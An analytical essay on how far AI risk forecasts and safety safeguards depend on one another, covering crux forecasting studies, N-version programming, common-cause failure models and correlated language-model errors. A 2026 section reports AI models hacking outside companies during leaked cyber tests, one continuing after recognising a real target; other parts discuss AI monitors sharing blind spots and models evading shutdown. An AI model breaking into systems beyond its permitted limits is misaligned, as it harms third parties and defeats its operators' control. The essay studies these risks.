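In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), and eleven were concerned about AI (AI safety researchers and other well-informed people). The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. The two groups debated online and in video calls, and by the end each could summarise the other's arguments well.

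The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, and several people who lowered their estimates cited new interest from governments.

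The two camps gave similar probabilities that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave 90%, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Learning that such AI will arrive can raise the risk estimate to at most 0.13% for someone who holds both of the sceptics' medians, and to at most 23% for someone who holds both of the concerned participants' medians. The disagreement must therefore be about what happens after such AI arrives.

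The participants tried to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The organisers selected 33 of about 250 ideas for forecasts of around ten minutes each, and four for longer study. For each crux, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did.

To compare the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's value of information (VOI), which is how much its answer is expected to change a forecaster's probability for the final outcome. Let C be the crux and U the catastrophe. Then

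VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, thinks a crux is 20% likely, and would lower the estimate to 6.2% if the crux happened. The estimates with and without the crux, weighted by their probabilities, must average to 25%, so the estimate if the crux doesn't happen is (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.062) / 0.8, or 29.7%. With natural logarithms, D is 0.123 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.006 for the rise to 29.7%. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives a VOI of 0.029.

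That number is hard to interpret alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the VOI of a perfect crux, one that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For a forecaster at 25%, a perfect crux has a VOI of 0.562, so the crux in the example resolves about 5% of the forecaster's uncertainty. The share is small because, although a fall from 25% to 6.2% is large, four times out of five the forecaster ends up less than five points from where they started.

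VOI also measures dependence. It is zero exactly when the forecaster treats the crux and the catastrophe as independent, and grows with the strength of the link, positive or negative. Six of the cruxes had a VOI of zero for the median member of each camp. They included fast economic growth in the United States and a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release. The median concerned participant thought such a law 80% likely, but put the risk at 21% with or without it.

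Each participant's most informative crux resolved a median of 5.3% of their uncertainty in the concerned camp and 9.5% in the sceptical camp. These figures may be too high, because they use the highest of 37 noisy scores for each participant, and the highest score is likely to be inflated by chance.

A crux can be informative to both camps without bringing them closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much learning the answer to each crux was expected to reduce the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant. One of the best cruxes by this measure was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

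| Median answers | Chance of this finding | Risk with it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

The finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, which is a strong dependence. But a rise from 0.1% to 1% still leaves the sceptic 24 points below the concerned camp, and the sceptics consider the finding very unlikely. Most of the expected convergence therefore has to come from the concerned camp becoming a little less worried if the finding has not been made by 2030.

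The gap was much smaller when the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. Many of the sceptics expect AI to become very powerful but think 2100 is too soon for the worst results, so it isn't surprising that events before 2030 settle so little of the disagreement.

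### Why the values of separate cruxes can't be added

Twenty cruxes that each resolve 5% of a forecaster's uncertainty would together resolve all of it only if each crux provided separate information.

The adversarial collaboration has a clear case of overlap, because participants considered the question about self-copying AI models twice, with slightly different wording. The question resolved 1.7% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty in a ten-minute forecast and 1.4% in a longer one. Adding these would give 3.1% for practically the same information. Less obvious overlaps are probably common. For example, one crux was whether developers would shut down an expensive AI system for seeking power, and another concerned power-seeking behaviour itself.

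Two cruxes can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose two rival countries each have an independent 50% chance of building a very powerful AI system. The risk of catastrophe is 18% if exactly one succeeds, because it may try to dominate the other, and 2% if both or neither do, so the overall risk is 10%. Learning that the first country has succeeded leaves the risk at 10%, since the second is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the same is true of news about the second country. Each crux alone therefore has a VOI of zero, but learning both answers moves the forecast to 2% or 18% and resolves 12% of the uncertainty.

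For a consistent forecaster, two cruxes together are worth at least as much as the better of the two, but their separate values don't determine how much more. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts conditional on several cruxes at once, so their data don't show how much of the disagreement all 37 would settle. Together, the cruxes could settle most of it or little more than the best one does alone.

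### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes the institute's attempt to find better cruxes. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewers first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for an event, usually by 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot, followed by a second event, often by 2050, and a third by 2070, each a stronger warning than the one before. The result was a conditional tree, a simplified Bayesian network that leads from near-term events to extinction.

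McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 questions with exact conditions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, spent about a minute on each question, then about twenty minutes on each of a smaller set. All eight put the risk of extinction at around 1% or lower, and their average was 0.25%. They rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold.

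Nine of the 13 interview questions resolved more uncertainty than any of the popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but with so few answers this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

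The comparison is somewhat biased towards the interviews. Most of the 13 questions from the interviews had already scored well in a first round of quick ratings, whereas the website questions were chosen largely for their popularity. People who write questions for these websites also usually want to know the answer for its own sake, rather than to find warning signs of extinction.

One forecaster also had a large effect on the result. The most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems would lock many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, or some other basic part of life. It resolved 3.6% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average, but 25% for this forecaster. They thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Half of their total risk therefore came from worlds in which it happened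 (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). Without this answer, the average for the interview questions resolving by 2030 would fall by about a third. In the quick round, the same person's answers had implied that the question resolved only 1.8% of their uncertainty.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that in such a small group an extreme opinion may represent a real faction in the wider population, so they keep it in the average. They also warn against putting much weight on the ratings. Across all the 2030 questions, VOI scores from the one-minute forecasts had a correlation of only 0.03 with those from the twenty-minute forecasts two months later.

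Eleven experts, whose average estimate of the risk was 17%, answered random subsets of the questions. The percentages below show how much uncertainty each question resolved on average.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems lock many people out of basic services or rights (by 2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap (by 2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
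| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power (by 2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians neglect it (by 2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No capable AI system shows good signs of alignment (by 2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Only four to six experts answered each question, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast in the last row. The experts raised their estimate of extinction by half on average if there was no aligned AI in 2070, while the superforecasters lowered theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AI as a sign that nobody had built highly capable AI at all. Two groups can therefore disagree about whether an event is positively or negatively correlated with extinction because they disagree about what else would be true if it happened.

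Of the interviewees' own 25 questions on alignment, ten joined it to another theme or joined two different themes, usually by requiring both conditions. The fourth event in the table is an example. McCaslin and colleagues note that one cannot tell from separate information about each condition whether the conditions reinforce one another or overlap. Adding cruxes presents the same difficulty.

### Sixteen scenarios

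McCaslin and colleagues ran another survey in early 2024 to build a tree with several events. They chose four events that the superforecasters had found informative: the lockout, the feasibility of extinction-level pathogens, the attempt to disable a power-seeking system, and a disaster in which AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little to prevent another.

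Seven superforecasters gave a probability for each of the sixteen possible combinations of four yes-or-no events, and then the probability of extinction in each combination. The sixteen combination probabilities had to add up to 100%, so the last one follows from the rest. That leaves 31 separate numbers, exactly as many as are needed to specify a complete joint distribution of five yes-or-no events (the four events and extinction). The method therefore does not assume that the events are independent or that they affect extinction risk independently. If two events carry the same information about extinction, a forecaster can express this by giving nearly the same risk for both together as for either one.

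On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 10.7 times the overall figure if all four events happened, and at 0.3 times if none did. The overall figure in this survey was 0.94%, so the two conditional risks are about 10% and 0.3%.

In their earlier answers to the single questions, individuals had on average multiplied their risk estimates by 13 for the lockout, 1.9 for the pathogens, 23 for the AI disaster and 2.4 for the attempted shutdown. Treating these updates as separate would mean multiplying them together, which gives about 1,400 and would turn the earlier average of 0.25% into an impossible 350%. Updates from separate questions therefore can't simply be multiplied together. The gap between 1,400 and 10.7 isn't a clean measure of overlap, though, because extreme individual answers inflate the separate averages and the overall figure had changed between surveys.

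McCaslin and colleagues also drew a smaller tree with just the pathogens and the AI disaster. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen, and a 6.21% risk of extinction if they did. Multiplying these gives 0.18%, so nearly a fifth of the total 0.94% risk comes from a combination they considered very unlikely. If neither event happened, the risk would halve.

The survey was partly meant to test whether some of the four events tend to happen together. The published discussion is mostly about extinction risk, but the 2.82% allows a rough check for this pair. In the earlier surveys, the superforecasters had put the pathogens at 39% and the AI disaster at 6%. With those figures, the probability of both would be 2.3% if they were independent and could be at most 6%. The 2.82% is consistent with a weak positive link, but the surveys took place months apart with slightly different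 groups. Averaging the answers of people who disagree can also create a positive link that none of them believes in, as with the pessimist and the optimist who both treated two safeguards as independent.

The averaging affects the risk figures too. McCaslin and colleagues averaged forecasters' probabilities for each scenario, separately averaged their estimates of extinction risk in that scenario, and multiplied the two averages. Suppose one forecaster thinks a scenario is 10% likely and carries a 1% extinction risk, while another thinks it is 1% likely and carries a 10% risk. Both think the scenario adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. But the two averages are each 5.5%, and their product is about 0.3%, three times either forecaster's estimate.

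A similar effect may have raised the total in the real survey. One superforecaster had moved from 0.1% to 0.4% since the previous summer, another from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five hadn't moved. Given the earlier average of about 0.25%, the seven people's own estimates can't have averaged much more than 0.8%, which is below the 0.94% in the tree. An analyst could avoid this by calculating each person's tree first and combining only the totals.

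It is unclear why those two people became more worried. McCaslin and colleagues mention events in the intervening months and the exercise of thinking through the scenarios as possible reasons. The second would fit support theory, since a list of sixteen scenarios describes several ways for things to go badly.

The equivalent diagram for the experts looks similar but contains much less information. It shows three events side by side, each with its own effect on the group's average risk of 17%. For example, the lockout multiplies that risk by 1.9, and reaching 2050 without a developer having to disable a power-seeking system multiplies it by 0.6. Because the experts had little time, they did not answer questions about combinations of events, so the diagram has no path through two of them.

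### Conditional forecasts and causes

The median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration put the risk of catastrophe at 9% if governments enforced an international pause in AI research by 2030, and at 22% if they didn't. The pause itself may account for only part of this difference, because a world in which governments agree to one probably differs in other ways too. Its leaders may take the danger more seriously or cooperate better, which might reduce the risk even without a pause.

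The difference can also make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be especially dangerous. Without a pause, the risk of catastrophe is 40% in that case and 10% otherwise, and a pause would reduce either figure by a quarter. The probability that governments agree to a pause is 50% in the first case, where AI looks dangerous, and 5% in the second. A forecaster with these beliefs should put the risk at 24% if there is a pause and 13% if there isn't, although a pause lowers the risk in both cases. The forecast is higher with a pause because a pause is evidence that AI is dangerous, and this outweighs the reduction in risk.

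Rosenberg and colleagues recognise that participants could interpret their question in two ways, considering either only the effect of the event itself or everything that its occurrence would reveal. Based on the written reasons, they believe most participants did the second. One concerned participant thought that a year of very fast economic growth would *lower* the risk, because humanity would have survived the arrival of the AI systems behind the growth.

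The second reading is the right one for building a joint probability, because C matters as evidence whether or not it causes anything. Both camps' most informative cruxes by 2030 depended on this kind of evidence. The sceptics' crux was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned camp's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their own estimates had halved. A change of opinion among researchers suggests that they have learned something, even though the change itself doesn't make AI safer.

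Someone choosing a policy needs the first reading. The Forecasting Research Institute lists conditional policy forecasts among its main activities, as a way to identify promising responses to global threats. These forecasts are reliable guides only if forecasters separate a policy's effect from the circumstances that would lead a government to adopt it. Forecasters can be asked to imagine that governments decide by lottery, so that the decision is not evidence about the world. They can also be asked about the policy separately for a dangerous world and a safer one, as in the example above.

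Forecasters may also imagine different versions of the same event. If the crux is whether an AI system resists being shut down, a forecaster who expects dangerous AI may picture a system defying a government, while one who doesn't may picture a minor fault that technically meets the conditions. Their conditional probabilities will then differ even if they would react the same way to any particular incident.

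### Coherence checks and conditional pairs

A forecaster's conditional answers can contradict their overall estimate. If someone gives extinction 1%, an event 20%, and extinction after that event 10%, then the event and extinction happen together 2% of the time, which is already more than the 1% for extinction as a whole. McCaslin and colleagues therefore checked every answer against the rule

P(U) ≥ P(U | C) × P(C)

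Although the forecasters had excellent records on ordinary questions, at first they often committed the conjunction fallacy, which means judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The survey software asked them to revise these answers, and the researchers contacted anyone whose answers still contained the error.

The rule is strict for people who think the risk is low. A sceptic who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% and considers an event 20% likely can't give more than 0.5% for extinction if that event happens. But a concerned forecaster who puts extinction at 25% can give any answer from 0 to 100% for the same event. The check removes contradictions, but it doesn't show whether the remaining conditional probabilities are sensible or whether people have updated too little.

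In a Metaculus conditional pair, forecasters give the probability of an outcome if another event happens, and again if it doesn't. Once the answer to the other event is known, the site cancels the half whose condition wasn't met and keeps the other open. Forecasters give the second probability directly, while the researchers in both of the institute's studies had to calculate it from the other answers. The pair also provides another check, because the overall probability must lie between the two. If a crowd gives 2% and 1% for the two halves but 3% for the outcome alone, the forecasts are inconsistent, perhaps because different people answered each question.

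McCaslin and colleagues put several of their most informative questions on Metaculus and Manifold, including the question about extinction. On Manifold, they used four conditional pairs to link four conditions to extinction. Each pair gives the complete joint distribution of its two events if someone also forecasts the condition, but the pairs do not show how the four conditions relate to one another. If two of the conditions came true, the pairs would provide no forecast for that combination, whereas the survey of sixteen scenarios does.

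These forecasts are also hard to score. Only one question in each conditional pair ever resolves, so nobody can check the forecasts on the other. If the outcome is extinction, forecasters who correctly predict it can't collect a reward, and only those who gave it a low probability can ever look accurate.

The near-term parts of the trees are easier to test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the same people again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether their estimates of extinction have changed as they predicted. This would extend Zhao and colleagues' comparison, made with students, between supposing that something is true and learning it. If the lockout happens and the superforecasters' estimates rise much more than they predicted, that would suggest they underestimated the dependence. The test would be imperfect because they will also have learned much else about AI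 by 2030. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where results arrive within hours and researchers can compare many conditional forecasts with what happened.

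## Measurements of failures that occur together

Nearly every link between factors described so far is based on someone's judgement. In some other fields, researchers have run supposedly separate safeguards side by side and counted how often they fail together.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. This protects against programming mistakes as long as the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

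Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

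Six of the programs never failed, and all but four gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, and three or more on less than one. Instead, two or more failed on 1,255 inputs, and three or more on 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The published counts also allow an estimate of how well a majority vote would have protected against failures. The table averages over every possible group of three programs and counts a vote as wrong when at least two of the three fail.

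| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Majority of three, from the observed failures | 37 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | 1 |

Voting makes failure about 19 times rarer, which may well be worth the money, but it would have made failure more than 600 times rarer if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson conclude only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

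The strength of the dependence varied widely from pair to pair. One program failed on 97 inputs, and a program from the other university, which failed on only 0.23% of all inputs, failed on 94 of those 97. But the program with the most failures (9,656) and another with 1,149 failed together on 15 inputs, compared with the 11 expected if their failures were independent.

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, since the preliminary analysis found that each one involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. More than one student, for example, overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This is the same hard-or-easy state as before, but it applies to each input separately.

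The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson say they don't know whether the result extends to other software. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

### The beta factor

Instead of giving a common cause its own probability, as in the earlier formula for two barriers, nuclear engineers can assign a fixed share of each unit's failures, called beta (β), to causes that affect the whole group. The model assumes that such a cause disables every unit at once, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software company's manual, explains. If each of two units fails with a small probability q, then approximately

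P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Suppose each of two units fails once in a thousand demands and the common-cause share is 10%. The probability that a shared cause disables both is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The probability that both fail from separate causes is 0.0009², which is less than one in a million. The units therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million demands, a hundred times less often. Adding a third identical unit hardly changes the result, because the shared cause disables it too.

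In Knight and Leveson's data, when one program failed, another program chosen at random also failed 1.8% of the time. That corresponds to a beta of about 2%, but the average pair still failed together 36 times as often as independence predicts. The beta model is too pessimistic about larger groups of voters. In nine out of ten joint failures, no more than four of the 27 programs failed, so a larger group would have helped.

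Nuclear analysts can estimate beta and similar parameters from records of past failures. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search power plant reports for equipment failures that contributed to common-cause events and enter them in a database. These estimates depend on having many similar components and a long record of their failures. An analyst who borrowed a 10% share for two AI safeguards would be using a figure from equipment with different weaknesses and a different operating history.

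### Language models that make the same mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and that people have started experimenting with N-version programming again. Its success depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two collections of multiple-choice answers. One contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and the other contained 71 models' answers to 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. If models had chosen at random among the wrong answers, these rates would have been 13% and 33%.

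Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared a basic design, or were more accurate. In the second collection, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Using models from different companies may therefore give less protection as the models improve.

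These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they can't be used directly as the probability that a second model fails given that the first has failed. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They make the same mistake on 2.4% of questions if they err independently, and on 12% if they always get the same questions wrong.

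Some agreement may also come from the questions. One wrong option can be more tempting than the others, so random choice is a low baseline. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong, which could account for part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, so the 20% isn't a rate of joint error. But it does show that nominally separate decisions can be far from independent.

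Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often anyway. They started from an existing one called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they instead agree on 91%, k is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions rather than 1%. When one model is wrong, the other is then wrong 55% of the time. Goel and colleagues' own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

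*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Shared mistakes matter for safety when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, partly because those models tended to be more accurate. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because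 a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark it as correct.

These studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only multiple-choice questions and did not establish causes. In Li's network-traffic tests, by contrast, errors at the two stages were not materially more correlated when both stages used the same model. These results may be compatible, because Li counted cases where both stages were wrong, while Kim and colleagues counted cases where two models were wrong in the same way.

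### Which alignment techniques might fail together

Errors on exam questions are a long way from failures of the methods that are meant to keep powerful AI systems safe. Dung and Mai look at those methods directly, asking which of seven alignment techniques are vulnerable to each of seven conditions:

- developers won't accept the cost of safety;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
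- systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- narrow training produces broadly harmful behaviour;
- checking a task is not much easier than doing it;
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | What developers do | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train a model on people's ratings of its answers | 5 |
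| AI feedback | Train it on another model's ratings, guided by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Have a weaker supervisor train a stronger model | 6 |
| AI debate | Have systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Find and adjust a model's internal representations | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
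| Iterated amplification | Have people split tasks among weaker systems, then train on the results | 2 |

All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. If Dung and Mai are right, adding either one to human feedback gives a developer little extra protection against those conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the only condition that clearly threatens both is the failure of good behaviour to carry over, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

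Dung and Mai judged each combination by argument, without running the techniques together or counting failures. Some of their judgements are also unsettled. Their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both.

Even a correct table of this kind would not contain a correlation. Dung and Mai count a condition if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques that share five conditions might both still work under all of them. The conditions also differ in likelihood. If there is a 1% chance that any shared condition occurs, the shared conditions can add at most one percentage point to the chance that both techniques fail, but if there is a 40% chance, they could account for most of it. The analysis is most useful for choosing which pairs of techniques to test together.

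### One contractor, several developers

A case from 2026 shows how separate companies can share a weakness. The contractor Irregular tests whether AI models can break into computer systems. Its tests use fictional companies on a network that is supposed to have no internet connection. In August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered an outside company's systems during such a test. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, report that Meta blamed an error by Irregular that left the model connected to the internet.

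In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which summarizes Guardian and Wall Street Journal reports in Romanian, also attributes these incidents to an internet connection that should have been off. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in Irregular's test environments too.

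The reports disagree about which incidents belong to this case. Antena 3 links Irregular to the July breach of the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The Record treats that breach as separate because the models escaped from a closed environment without Irregular's mistake. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026). The evidence suggests that Google's case involved the same contractor and a similar mistake, but not necessarily the same fault.

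Meta and Google shared a supplier, so they can't be assumed to have contained their models independently, even though they are rivals. Like other common causes, a shared supplier makes it more likely that all the developers fail together but less likely that at least one fails, if each developer's own chance of failure stays the same.

The models did not all behave the same way once they were online. Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised that a company was real. Anthropic's incidents involved three models, and CyberScoop reports that one stopped, one continued after recognising that its target was real, and one noticed signs that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise. At least by the companies' accounts, then, some models stopped themselves even though containment had failed for all of them.

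Estimating dependence requires the number of tests as well as the number of incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three incidents. The law firm Lowenstein notes that these involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation. That is one affected run in about 23,500, but runs in the same faulty environment aren't separate trials of containment. Irregular's own review did not give a total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Without comparable counts for other developers and contractors, nobody can calculate how much more likely a containment failure at Google was, given one at Meta.

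Records of AI incidents may improve. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out voluntary practices that include notifying the government when AI agents break the limits their operators set. These reports would be much more useful for estimating dependence if developers also said how many tests they had run and which suppliers and safeguards they had used.

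### From measured rates to existential risk

The effect of a given common-cause share depends on how reliable the safeguards are. A 10% share makes the two nuclear units a hundred times more likely to fail together. For two safeguards that each fail half the time, it raises the chance of a double failure only from 25% to about 26%. The share would have to be 78% to reach the 41% in the hard-or-easy example. The failure rates in the survival-story estimates are mostly high, so a modest common-cause share taken from engineering would barely change those estimates.

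A measured correlation can also miss the dependence that matters most to a forecaster. Suppose the world is in the easy state of that example, where each safeguard fails 10% of the time. Researchers who ran thousands of tests would find that both fail together 1% of the time, the rate expected if the failures were independent. Yet before the tests, a forecaster who didn't know the state was right to give the second failure an 82% chance if the first occurred. The tests would reveal the state and so lower the forecaster's estimates of both failure rates, but they wouldn't measure the 82%.

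This works only if the tests are relevant to the systems in the forecast. Today's models may be easy to align even if much more capable ones are not, so tests on them might reveal little about how hard the more capable ones are to align. Goel and colleagues' results on exam questions give some reason to worry that errors will become more alike as models improve, but nobody has shown that the trend extends to safety techniques.

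Dependence is also hard to measure when safeguards are very reliable. If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 100 million cases. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence between separately written programs when the required reliability is this high.

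I don't think any of the figures here, whether Li's correlation of 0.30, Kim and colleagues' 60% or a nuclear beta of 10%, should be used directly in an existential risk model. They are good evidence against assuming independence by default for systems that share designs, training methods or suppliers. For a narrow part of a model, such as two AI monitors that watch the same system, developers could measure the dependence themselves by running both monitors on the same realistic cases and publishing how often each one misses a problem and how often both do.
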